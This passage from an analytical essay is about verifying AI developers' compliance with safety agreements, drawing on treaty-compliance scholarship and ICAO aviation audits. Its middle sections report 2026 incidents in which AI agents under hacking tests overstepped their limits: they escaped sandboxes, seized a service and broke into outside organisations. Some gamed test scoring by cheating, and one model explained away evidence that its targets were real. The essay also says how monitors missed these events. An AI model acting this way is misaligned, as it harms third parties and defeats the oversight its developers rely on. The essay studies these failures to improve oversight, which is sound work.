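Chayes and Chayes call these reasons "defences", in the legal sense, and a state can rely on them only if it has acted in good faith. They accept that some breaches are deliberate. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required new early-warning radars to stand at the edge of the country and face outwards. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, facing north-east across Siberia. It maintained for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, then admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Chayes and Chayes also say that nobody can prove statistically how often states comply with treaties. They adopt the working assumption that states are inclined to comply because it is useful to people who want treaties to work better.

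In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance is generally good but think it proves little. They imagine a school board member who has cut the music budget. She attends concerts at home and in a district that made no cuts, counts the wrong notes, and finds equally few in both. She concludes that orchestras don't need rehearsals, without considering that the orchestras with less time to rehearse may have chosen easier pieces.

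States may likewise choose easy treaties. Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. States gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so it takes a stronger threat of retaliation to deter them. In their model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100%, the threat of two rounds of retaliation can protect a 5% cut, but even the threat of retaliating forever cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%.

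Their examples fit this fairly well. Most of the cuts in ozone-damaging emissions came before countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol. Countries repeatedly violated the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, even though it did limit what navies could build. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20% heavier than announced. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were close to 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. The extra 3,000 tons can't have been an accident, but American officials did find a clause allowing extra weight for protection against air and submarine attack. The carriers can therefore illustrate both cheating and an unclear treaty.

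Downs and colleagues find it harder to explain the arms treaties that ended the Cold War, which made deep cuts with no provision for enforcement. They suggest the cuts were less deep than they look, because the Soviet system that would have kept the weapons was gone. That explanation fits the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles less well, because the two sides signed it four years before the Soviet Union broke up.

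Their point about easy treaties applies to AI. Good compliance with the White House accord, which doesn't slow its signatories down, would be very weak evidence that they would observe a rule that delayed them by six months.

Tallberg (2002), in *Paths to Compliance*, thinks the two sides have set up a false choice. He finds that governments in the European Union break the rules both because they gain from it and because their administrations are weak, and that combining help with pressure gets them to comply. The EU gives members money, guidance and extra time. If a member still appears to be breaking a rule, the European Commission starts with an informal conversation, which clears up misunderstandings. It then sends a formal notice, then a written legal opinion, and finally takes the case to the European Court of Justice. A member that ignores the court's judgment faces daily fines.

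| Stage, 1978–2000 | Cases | Share of formal notices |
|---|---|---|
| Formal notice | 15,577 | 100% |
| Legal opinion | 5,900 | 38% |
| Referral to the court | 1,737 | 11% |

Between 1997 and 2000, the Commission proposed fines of up to €264,000 a day in 21 cases. The court had to impose only one, on Greece, for dumping waste in Crete.

This sequence helps separate the causes of a breach. A government that misread the rule complies when someone explains it, and one that lacked money can comply when it gets some. A government still in breach after an explanation, assistance and a deadline has fewer excuses. But the sorting is rough, because about 20% of Italy's cases reached the court and under 3% of Denmark's, which may reflect slow Italian administration as much as defiance. Some cases also ended in a bargain with the Commission, which isn't quite the same as compliance.

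Tallberg attributes part of the EU's success to having a prosecutor and a court with authority over its member states. Rival powers in AI have neither. They may also have little time, since a developer that gains three months by breaking a rule could finish what it wanted to do before the second warning letter arrived.

### When carelessness is profitable

Safety work takes time and money, and doing it badly saves both. A developer that wants to break an agreement can therefore sign it, announce a safety programme, and deliberately run the programme poorly, without building a secret data centre. If its rivals punish intentional violations but forgive incompetence, it has an incentive to appear incompetent.

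Suppose skipping a set of tests is worth $500 million to a developer. Its rivals will fine it $2 billion if they can prove it skipped them on purpose, and will only send advice if they can't. If they have a 10% chance of proving it, the expected fine is $200 million, so cheating is profitable. The more lenient rivals are about honest mistakes, the more apparent mistakes they will see, because developers can pass off cheating as error. Three hypothetical developers show how hard it can be to tell the two apart.

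The first company promises to test every model thoroughly before release. It assigns the tests to twenty people, who would need six months, but schedules the release in two. They work hard and finish about a third of the tests. No one on the team has done anything wrong, and the company can truthfully say that it lacked the capacity. But a rich company can usually hire more people, unlike a country short of chemists, which can't train them quickly, so the company's lack of capacity is a budget decision. The directors may still have honestly misjudged the workload. The best evidence of whether they did would be the team's requests for more staff and the answers they got. Failing that, an inspector could look at how the company runs things it cares about. If engineers monitor the billing system around the clock, the company evidently knows how to organise a night shift, so inability probably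 doesn't explain why nobody monitors the agents at night.

The second developer avoids any test that it might fail. It can say, again truthfully, that it has no evidence of danger. It may still face a charge of recklessness, since the *Model Penal Code* covers someone who consciously disregards a substantial risk that some fact is true. The developer need only be aware of a substantial risk that its model has hidden aims. If it ran an early version of a test, got a bad result and dropped the test, it was probably aware of that risk. It could reply that the test was flawed, which would often be reasonable because many tests of AI systems are.

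Letting the developer choose and mark its own tests doesn't solve this, even if everyone is conscientious. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defences in space, but Congress insisted that tests comply with the traditional reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A special legal unit in the Defense Department reviewed every test. It approved devices that could not work as real components of a defence, usually because their power was limited in ways outsiders couldn't necessarily see. Chayes and Chayes think the unit applied its rules conscientiously. But the rules were secret, no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and the United States would probably not have accepted the same assurance from the Soviet Union.

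The third developer sincerely believes that the risk is negligible. It makes the same argument as Menlove, perhaps with better reason. Its rivals can at least hold it to its own estimate. If it puts the probability of a $1 trillion loss at 0.01%, it should be willing to spend up to $100 million to prevent that loss. If it won't spend $10 million, its rivals can show that it is careless without disputing its estimate. They can also expect it to look into warnings, as a prudent man would have done during those five weeks.

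If it does all this, and declines only the precautions whose cost its risk estimate doesn't justify, the case for calling it negligent is weak. A rival who still does so is claiming that 0.01% is an unreasonable estimate, which is hard to establish when informed people disagree so widely. A standard of care that doesn't depend on the developer's beliefs works well for cheap precautions and unanswered warnings, but much less well for costly precautions against a danger that some competent people doubt.

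An honest developer's uncorrected mistakes can look like bad faith because people are more likely to notice mistakes that get in their way. Suppose an honest developer makes twenty errors, ten that slow its work and ten that speed it up. Engineers frustrated by the delays soon find nine of the ten errors that cause them. Nobody is looking for the other ten, and only three come to light. An inspector who then arrives finds eight uncorrected errors, seven of which speed up the work, and could wrongly conclude that they were deliberate.

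### Checking competence without judging motive

For some purposes, a rival can ignore the motive. An untested model is equally dangerous whether the company forgot the test or dodged it. An inspector can record that the test is missing, set a date for running it and return to check, which is roughly how the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, audits states' safety oversight. The developer does not have to admit anything at either visit. This probably makes it easier to let the inspector in, because a company or government will much more readily accept that it has a fault to correct than that it lied.

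The consequences can also be independent of motive. Downs and colleagues argue that a penalty deters if the violator expects to lose at least what it gained, whether or not the penalty is fair to the violator. Suppose that a developer gains three months by skipping tests and has a 50% chance of being found out. If anyone with missing tests had to pause for more than six months, the developer would expect to lose more time than it gained. The rule would also give an honest but disorganised developer a strong reason to get organised.

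Such a rule gives an honest developer that discovers its own mistake a motive to conceal it, so it can turn negligence into bad faith. A shorter pause for faults that a developer reports before the inspector finds them would reduce this problem, although a developer could still wait until the day before the inspection to report them. A penalty also won't do much for a developer that can't do any better. That developer needs help, and its motive matters again in deciding whether to give it, because knowledge that makes one developer's systems safer might let another move faster.

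A developer's response to an offer of help can suggest whether its failings come from negligence or bad faith. A developer that lacks skill has reason to accept, while one that benefits from its failings may find excuses to refuse. This is weak evidence, though, because an honest developer might also refuse to let a competitor's engineers near its models. A refusal would be more suspicious if the help came from a neutral body.

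A check on competence can't find what nobody has shown the inspector. Safety engineers visiting the radar near Krasnoyarsk might have found it very well run, even though it violated the ABM Treaty. Likewise, a developer could keep its declared models under excellent control while training a forbidden one elsewhere, and its high marks would make the deception easier by reassuring everyone. Finding the forbidden model requires arms control methods, such as counting chips and looking for unexplained power use. Rivals who fear both carelessness and cheating would have to pay for both kinds of inspection.

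## Safety failures at developers that take the risk seriously

During 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into the systems of outside organisations while testers were measuring their hacking skills, although none of the tests was supposed to involve a real target. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have warned about losing control of AI for years, and neither company seems to have been cheating. Their failures are therefore about the closest publicly known examples of a competence gap without bad faith.

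### OpenAI and the June alert

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack to learn which safeguards they need. It switches off some safeguards for these tests and relies on a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, to keep each model off the internet. The agents were also meant to work separately. The company already had a response plan for safety incidents and automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

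The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives this sequence:

- **Late May.** An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June.** A security alert goes off. Staff trace it to a hacking test and see that agents are using a shared software service as a message board. The staff on call advise that there is no need to stop the test.
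- **4–5 July.** The agents' activity crashes the service. Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of it, and they take it offline and rebuild it.
- **7 July.** Hacking tests resume. Agents are back on the internet the next day.
- **11–13 July.** Agents break into Hugging Face.
- **19–21 July.** Another alert leads OpenAI to the agents. It connects them with the break-in on the 20th, tells Hugging Face, and goes public on the 21st.

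Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. The June alert was the worst case, because staff had two weeks' warning and had correctly traced the activity to the test. Yet the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. OpenAI also admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its reasoning monitors, which covered many training runs and most internal coding, were not running on these tests. It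 estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be a little generous, since OpenAI improved its monitoring with the incident in mind.

Two researchers from the non-profit METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. Many had already got the right answer by cheating but wrongly expected the scorer to reject it.

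METR did not examine how OpenAI had handled the warnings or whether its planned fixes were adequate, because both were outside the agreed scope. The public account of who knew what in June therefore comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI had little reason to invent an embarrassing alert, but it may have had reasons to omit others. METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's text. METR says it kept in mind the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, but it stands by its conclusions.

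On that account, OpenAI looks negligent. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent". Whether anyone was reckless depends on what the on-call staff understood on 27 June, which the published reports don't establish.

### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic had spent the spring on closely related problems. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap includes the goal that its models "do not autonomously cause harm". In April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It also froze changes to its production training tasks for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of the tasks as faulty. But Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work missed evaluations, above all those that outside firms ran for it.

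Irregular is a security company that builds simulated networks for models to attack. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. In one test, models took credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

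Anthropic began checking its test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it searched 141,006 runs and had found break-ins at three organisations by the next day. It contacted them on 27 July and went public on the 30th. The two it reached had not noticed the break-ins. The earliest break-in known at the time dated from April, and in a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar doubted that the company's own systems would ever have caught them. The criticism seems fair, because Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the test environment's settings, which nobody had checked properly.

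Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth break-in, from January, because the AI agents looking for relevant records overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found these tests in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which had not yet begun its independent investigation of the incidents. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

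Anthropic also corrected its explanation of the incidents, after six weeks of further work. It had been honest, but the explanation it gave first was the more comfortable one. In July, it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models believed they were in a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. When researchers reran parts of the most worrying incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says that its models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified their actions. A developer can close an open connection in minutes, but a model that reasons like this could do harm wherever its other safeguards fail.

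Anthropic's other lapse followed a similar pattern, though it did not involve misalignment. The company had built filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons but failed to run them on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### One contractor, four developers

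Irregular was also testing for Anthropic's competitors. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI had also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. The OpenAI incident was separate from the Hugging Face attack. An Irregular spokesperson called Meta's incident the "exact same" problem with the test environment that another customer had already disclosed, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*.

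Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains what went wrong in one scenario. Its engineers invented a company for the models to attack and checked for real companies with the same name, but missed a little-known website that used it. The models had internet access, and a few attacked the real site. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps in. Monitoring software helped little because nearly everything a model does in a hacking test looks like an attack.

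Irregular traces the problem to this single scenario and says later disclosures were not materially separate incidents. That explanation must be incomplete, because Anthropic's first three incidents took place in three different scenarios, all of which had the open connection. The Record noted that Irregular did not give the total number of incidents.

In May, Google's Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a test by the cybersecurity firm Irregular, once by guessing a password and twice by using publicly available login details. Irregular told the affected developers in late July. Google confirmed the break-ins only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them, according to the Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

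| Case | Break-in | Developer knew | Public knew of the developer's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | 9 September |
| Google | May | By late July | 18 September |

OpenAI and Anthropic were slow mainly in noticing their incidents, whereas Google took at least seven weeks to tell the public what it knew. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, says in Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* that it did inform the three companies. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended and the model had stopped each time. But the model stopped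 only after it had got into the companies' systems, so this is not very reassuring. Google also says the behaviour was not misalignment, which is much the same as what Anthropic said about its own models in July, before it looked more closely.

The leaders of these four companies differ widely in how much they say they fear AI, but the same contractor's mistake affected all four companies. Any of them could have checked whether the connection was closed. Government testers have also had this problem. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access.

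### What an outsider could have found beforehand

The open connection was the easiest fault to find. A reviewer could have found it by trying to load a web page from one of Irregular's test machines, provided the review covered contractors as well as the developer. Comparing a list of monitors with a list of everything they were supposed to cover would have exposed the gap at OpenAI, and probably the one in Anthropic's filters. A drill would have shown whether the staff on call knew when to stop a test.

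OpenAI's models had also never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board were among those 198. METR says that many of the agents looking for a way to cheat had been given impossible tasks. A reviewer who knew about the unsolved tasks might have asked whether anyone had confirmed that they could be solved, and what a very persistent agent would do if they couldn't.

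Reading records afterwards is a much less reliable check. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts. Its first search found six bad runs among the 141,006, so a random 1% sample would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of them:

1 − 0.99<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.06.

A reviewer would have had to sample about 39% of the runs to have a 95% chance of picking one that contained the break-in, and would still have had to recognise it among thousands of legitimate simulated attacks.

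Some of the failings would probably have escaped any review. OpenAI's agents got out through previously unknown flaws in a supplier's software. A reviewer could have recommended a second barrier, but could not have listed those flaws. Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal how badly its models would explain away evidence, and the company had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Even some of the monitors it has built since would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the setting as simulated.

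The faults a reviewer could have found also look more obvious in hindsight than they were at the time. A reviewer visiting either company in May would have seen dozens of gaps without knowing which would matter. She might also have been impressed by OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents, or by Anthropic's 150 reassigned engineers. Irregular was itself an outside assessor that leading developers trusted.

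### Why the open look worse than the silent

One could object that this record is unfair to the companies that publish most. Anthropic has described four incidents in detail, while a developer that never searched its logs has none to describe. The objection is largely right. The number of incidents the public hears about is roughly

incidents that occurred × share detected × share disclosed.

Suppose one developer has five incidents, detects four and publishes all four, while another has forty, detects four and publishes one. Judged by published incidents, the first looks four times worse, even though it had one-eighth as many. The number of published incidents also depends on how much testing a developer does. Anthropic's six bad runs were about one in 23,500, so at the same rate a developer that had done only 10,000 runs would most likely have had none.

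A clean record therefore means little unless someone has looked for failures. METR (2026) says that an initial scan of its own evaluations has found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This is weak evidence that no such hacking occurred, but it is better than the absence of reports from a company that has not searched.

Some disclosures also take more candour than others. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI's role might well have come out anyway. The organisations Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet for longer. A rival judging competence should credit Anthropic for searching and for publishing the size of the search, but should still count against it the months in which nobody checked the connection.

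### Pauses, new rules and a shelved model

Both companies gave up time and money in response. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible for the attack. In August it paused one kind of training for models it meant to release, and on 26 August it said its largest planned training run was still on hold. It restarted that run two days later, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

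Of the permanent changes, OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts most directly addresses what went wrong. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. This reverses the default on 27 June, when the test kept running unless someone saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI now also requires reasoning monitors on all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. Anthropic has asked outside testers to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed, to check that the tasks are possible, and to monitor runs as they happen. It has also built a system that blocks attempted escapes in real time. These changes are sensible, but the companies designed them in response to the failures they had just had.

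OpenAI had another failure within weeks. On 20 September, an agent in training bypassed the company's internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models. It had evidently not yet blocked every way around its restrictions, but it reacted much faster than it had in June.

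OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is better evidence of competence than a pause after an accident, because OpenAI found the problem before the public had the model and accepted a commercial loss. But withholding a release does not protect anyone from what a model does inside the company. A research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

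## How ICAO audits countries' safety oversight, and how well it works

Since the 1990s, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, has audited whether each government can keep its own aviation industry safe. No other programme has checked so many governments' supervision of a dangerous industry for so long. The auditors assess competence rather than honesty. They examine the national authorities that license pilots, inspect airlines and investigate crashes, not the airlines themselves, and score the authorities' work as a percentage.

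### From a voluntary scheme to a compulsory one

Countries let in one another's airliners largely on trust. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, which created ICAO, a government normally accepts the certificates another government has issued to its own pilots and aircraft, as long as the issuing government applies ICAO's minimum standards. According to ICAO's *Transition to a Comprehensive Systems Approach for Audits* (2004), every state therefore has a "vested interest" in how well the others supervise aviation. Yet for decades ICAO wrote standards without regularly checking whether governments applied them.

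In January 1990, a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel while waiting to land in New York and crashed, killing 73 people. In August 1992, the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), independently began assessing the regulators of countries whose airlines flew to the United States or wanted to. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, FAA inspectors look at a country's aviation laws, the funding of its aviation authority and the qualifications of the authority's staff. The foundation also quotes an FAA manager as saying that they check for "political will". From 1994 the FAA published its verdicts, so a country's airlines could lose passengers as well as routes after a bad one.

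ICAO's Assembly, where all the member states meet, took up the same problem weeks after the FAA began. It noted a concern that some states might have difficulty carrying out their oversight duties, and called on others to help them with money and expertise, according to ICAO's *The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. ICAO began auditing states in 1996, but only those that asked. By October 1998, 85 of the 185 members had asked and ICAO had audited 70, its Council president, Assad Kotaite, told Warwick of Flight International. The 100 that had not asked probably included many of the states that most needed an audit, since a government that suspects its inspectors are poor has little reason to seek confirmation.

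In November 1997 the heads of the national authorities met in Montreal and agreed on a common strategy. The following autumn, the Assembly passed Resolution A32-11, which set up "regular, mandatory, systematic and harmonized" audits of every member state. The audits began in January 1999. Kotaite said that nobody had questioned the budget of $5 million for three years, perhaps because it came to only about $27,000 per country.

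The mild terms help explain why governments, which rarely volunteer for compulsory inspection, passed this resolution without a vote. Flight International reported at the time that members had agreed that nobody should use the results for anything but safety, to prevent commercial exploitation. Kotaite disliked sanctions and promised technical help. He thought that states fell short because they lacked information, money or legislation, not political will. Chayes and Chayes take a similar view of treaties in general.

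The FAA's programme probably mattered too. A government that expects a foreign regulator to judge it anyway may well prefer a judge it has a say in choosing, particularly when its airlines compete with those of the regulator's country. The resolution ICAO drafted for its Assembly in 2004 fits this explanation, because it urged states to accept the "primacy" of ICAO's results before deciding whether to do their own audits. The FAA still continued its assessments.

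At first the auditors covered only personnel licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. From 2005 they covered all of ICAO's safety standards and visited each state at least once every six years. ICAO budgeted $8.6 million for three years of this wider programme, or about $90,000 per state at the planned rate of 32 audits a year. The cost was this low partly because governments lent experts to ICAO.

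In May 2006, seven years after compulsory audits began, the heads of the national authorities agreed to post audit results on ICAO's public website. Since January 2013, ICAO has used what it calls continuous monitoring. It collects information from states all the time and decides which ones to visit according to risk, instead of visiting every state in a fixed cycle.

### What the auditors look for

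ICAO divides a state's safety oversight into eight "critical elements". The first five cover setting up the oversight system, and the last three cover putting it into practice.

| Critical element | What the state needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | An aviation law that lets officials enforce the rules and gives inspectors access to aircraft and records |
| 2. Regulations | Detailed rules that match ICAO's standards |
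| 3. Organisation | An authority with clear duties, enough staff and enough money |
| 4. Qualified staff | Minimum qualifications and continuing training for its experts |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Up-to-date procedures, equipment and safety information for inspectors |
| 6. Licensing | Checks on people and companies before they may operate |
| 7. Surveillance | Planned inspections of those who already hold a licence |
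| 8. Resolution of safety issues | A system for getting faults corrected on time, by force of law if necessary |

Auditors work through a standard list of questions, which had 790 in its 2020 edition. Each question belongs to one critical element and to one of eight audit areas: legislation, organisation, personnel licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation services, and aerodromes. Auditors might check whether the authority keeps track of the faults its inspectors find at airlines. Every state gets the same questions, except those that don't apply to it. For example, a country that builds no aircraft doesn't have to show that it can approve an aircraft design.

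The burden of proof is on the state. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, auditors record a deficiency whenever they can't obtain enough evidence that the state complies. An authority that inspects its airlines thoroughly but keeps no records will therefore do badly. This seems harsh on an honest authority, but it means the auditors don't have to prove that anyone was careless or dishonest.

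When ICAO identifies a deficiency, it issues a "finding" and marks the related question as not satisfactory. The state then submits a plan to correct the deficiency and must show ICAO that it has carried out the plan. ICAO can check a new law or written procedure from its offices in Montreal, but it generally has to send another team to check inspections and enforcement. It closes a finding only after the state has corrected every fault the finding describes.

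At the end of 2024, the programme had 114 active auditors. The countries that lend it long-term experts include the United States and China, rivals that the programme also audits. ICAO reports that 94% of the states that gave feedback were satisfied with its visits. This suggests that states find the process fair, but it is weak evidence that the audits are rigorous.

### How the score works, and what it hides

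ICAO calls its score effective implementation (EI). It is the number of satisfactory answers as a percentage of the questions that apply to the state. A state with 480 satisfactory answers to 700 applicable questions has an EI of

480 / 700 × 100 ≈ 68.6%,

which is almost exactly the world average. For comparison, Australia scored 95% after an audit in 2017 and came sixth in the world, as Creedy (2018), in *Australian safety oversight in ICAO global top six*, reported.

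Two states can score 68.6% in very different ways. Suppose 400 of the 700 questions cover laws, staff and procedures, and the other 300 cover licensing, surveillance and correcting faults.

| | Satisfactory on what it has set up (of 400) | Satisfactory on what it does (of 300) | EI |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 200 (50%) | 280 (93%) | 68.6% |
| State B | 380 (95%) | 100 (33%) | 68.6% |

State A has outdated laws and few written procedures, but it inspects its airlines and makes them fix what is wrong. If an airline challenges an inspector in court, the law may not support her. State B has excellent laws, perhaps copied from another country, but hardly anyone to apply them, so most passengers would be safer flying in State A.

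ICAO knows about this problem and calculates a separate score for the last three critical elements, which would be 93% for State A and 33% for State B. It also publishes results by audit area. But newspapers and ministers tend to quote the overall score, and a government that wants to raise that score quickly will find it easier to pass regulations than to train inspectors.

The overall score also gives every question the same weight. In the example, each is worth a seventh of a percentage point, whether it concerns airlines' compliance with safety rules or the paperwork for telling ICAO how national rules differ from its own. ICAO has therefore marked some questions that have a large effect on operational safety as priorities, and calculates a separate score for them. A state that does badly on these questions is more likely to have a serious problem, even if its overall score is good.

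### Who punishes a state that fails

When auditors find a gap too serious to leave to the ordinary correction plan, ICAO calls it a significant safety concern. This means that the state is not supervising its airlines and aircraft well enough to be sure they are safe, not that any particular one is unsafe. The worry is that nobody can then say which of its airlines are safe.

ICAO can't ground an airline or close an airport. It passes its detailed findings to all member states "to facilitate any actions that they may deem necessary", according to the notes to its public table of scores. The public sees a red flag beside the country's name. Any penalty comes from other governments, which decide whether to keep letting the country's airlines in.

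The FAA sorts countries into two categories based on its own assessment rather than ICAO's score. Category 1 countries have a regulator that meets ICAO's standards, and Category 2 countries don't. Airlines from a Category 2 country may continue their existing flights to the United States under closer inspection, but they can't add routes, and American airlines can't sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers.

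The European Union has kept an air safety list since 2006. It can ban a single airline or, if it has lost confidence in a country's regulator, every airline that regulator has certified. In 2007 it banned all Indonesian airlines after a series of crashes, then readmitted them gradually and lifted the last of the bans in June 2018. A country-wide ban at first treats safe and unsafe airlines alike, which is unfair to the safe ones but gives them a strong reason to press their government for better inspectors.

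Thailand shows how the system can work from start to finish. In January 2015, ICAO's auditors found that the Thai authority had been certifying airlines without checking them properly. Its staff of inspectors had not kept up with the airlines' rapid growth. Japan and South Korea soon barred new flights by Thai airlines but let existing ones continue. ICAO put up the red flag on 18 June, after Thailand had missed a deadline of about three months.

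The Thai government replaced the old department that October with a new regulator, which began recertifying the country's international airlines from scratch with help from British experts. In December the FAA moved Thailand to Category 2, while the European Union decided the same month not to ban any Thai airlines. ICAO removed the red flag in October 2017, after checking that Thailand had fixed the problem. The FAA did not restore Thailand to Category 1 until April 2025.

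Auditors found Thailand's weak oversight without a crash to prompt them, and Thailand repaired it under pressure from other countries. That pressure depended on Thai airlines wanting to fly to those countries. No Thai airline was flying to the United States when the FAA downgraded Thailand, so the downgrade mainly affected future plans, which may help explain why the matter lasted more than nine years. A state whose airlines fly only domestically would have even less to lose.

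The different verdicts in December 2015 also show that regulators can respond to the same audit in different but defensible ways. European officials gave Thailand's government the benefit of the doubt because it was visibly trying to meet the standard. The Americans had asked whether Thailand met the standard at that moment, and it didn't.

Kotaite had doubts about penalties from the start. "Boycotting a country will not make its airspace safe," he told Warwick, and foreign airliners do still have to fly through that airspace and land at the country's airports. But the Thai government seems to have moved much faster after other countries began refusing flights by Thai airlines.

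### Ten years of results

According to ICAO, the average EI across 159 of its 193 member states rose from 62.47% in 2014 to 68.67% in 2024. In July 2026, ICAO announced with its latest Safety Report that the average for 2025 was 69%. Progress was uneven across the eight critical elements.

| Critical element | 2014 | 2024 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | 73.9% | 78.3% | +4.4 |
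| Regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% | +9.1 |
| Organisation | 60.8% | 72.6% | +11.8 |
| Qualified staff | 48.5% | 63.2% | +14.7 |
| Guidance and tools | 63.8% | 71.7% | +7.9 |
| Licensing | 69.4% | 74.0% | +4.6 |
| Surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% | +4.5 |
| Resolution of safety issues | 55.1% | 57.1% | +2.0 |

The five elements that a state can largely set up in an office rose by 9.6 points on average, and the three that it has to carry out rose by 3.7. States have moved somewhat toward State B. Resolving safety issues was the weakest element by 2024, at 57.14%, and had also improved least. That is the most troubling figure in the report, because an inspection doesn't make anyone safer if nobody corrects what the inspector finds. The US National Academies similarly concluded that audits of offshore oil operations are not enough to improve safety unless the operator takes corrective action.

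The main obstacle seems to be a shortage of qualified staff. About 45% of states can't reliably attract and keep enough experts, partly because airlines pay more. A similar share lack a full programme of airline inspections. Accident investigation is the weakest of the eight audit areas, with an average score of 56.1%. Only 44% of states have an investigating body independent of the regulator and the courts, so elsewhere the officials who approved an airline may also investigate its crashes.

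The audits themselves may account for some of the improvement on paper. In air navigation, auditors often find that an authority has written its technical guidance to mirror ICAO's questions, which improves its answers in the audit, but inspectors can't learn from it what to verify or how. Any published list of questions encourages this. A secret list would be worse in other ways, since states couldn't prepare for it and would have more reason to suspect the auditors of favouritism.

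Results also vary a great deal from one audit to the next. Of the 89 cases in which ICAO could compare a state's latest full audit with an earlier one, 50 had gone up, by 20.76 points on average, and 39 had gone down, by 15.34. The average change works out at

(50 × 20.76 − 39 × 15.34) / 89 ≈ 4.94 points.

ICAO takes this as a sign that the programme improves oversight. That may be true, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because ICAO chooses whom to audit partly by earlier results. States that did unusually badly are more likely to be audited again, and an unusually bad result tends to be followed by a better one even if nothing has changed.

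In 47 of the 89 cases, the score rose or fell by at least 15 points. Oversight can deteriorate quickly if a small authority loses a few inspectors to an airline, and it can recover if the government finds the money to hire them back. Different auditors and revised questions probably explain some of the changes too. Whatever the cause, a score from eight years ago is a poor guide to a state's oversight today.

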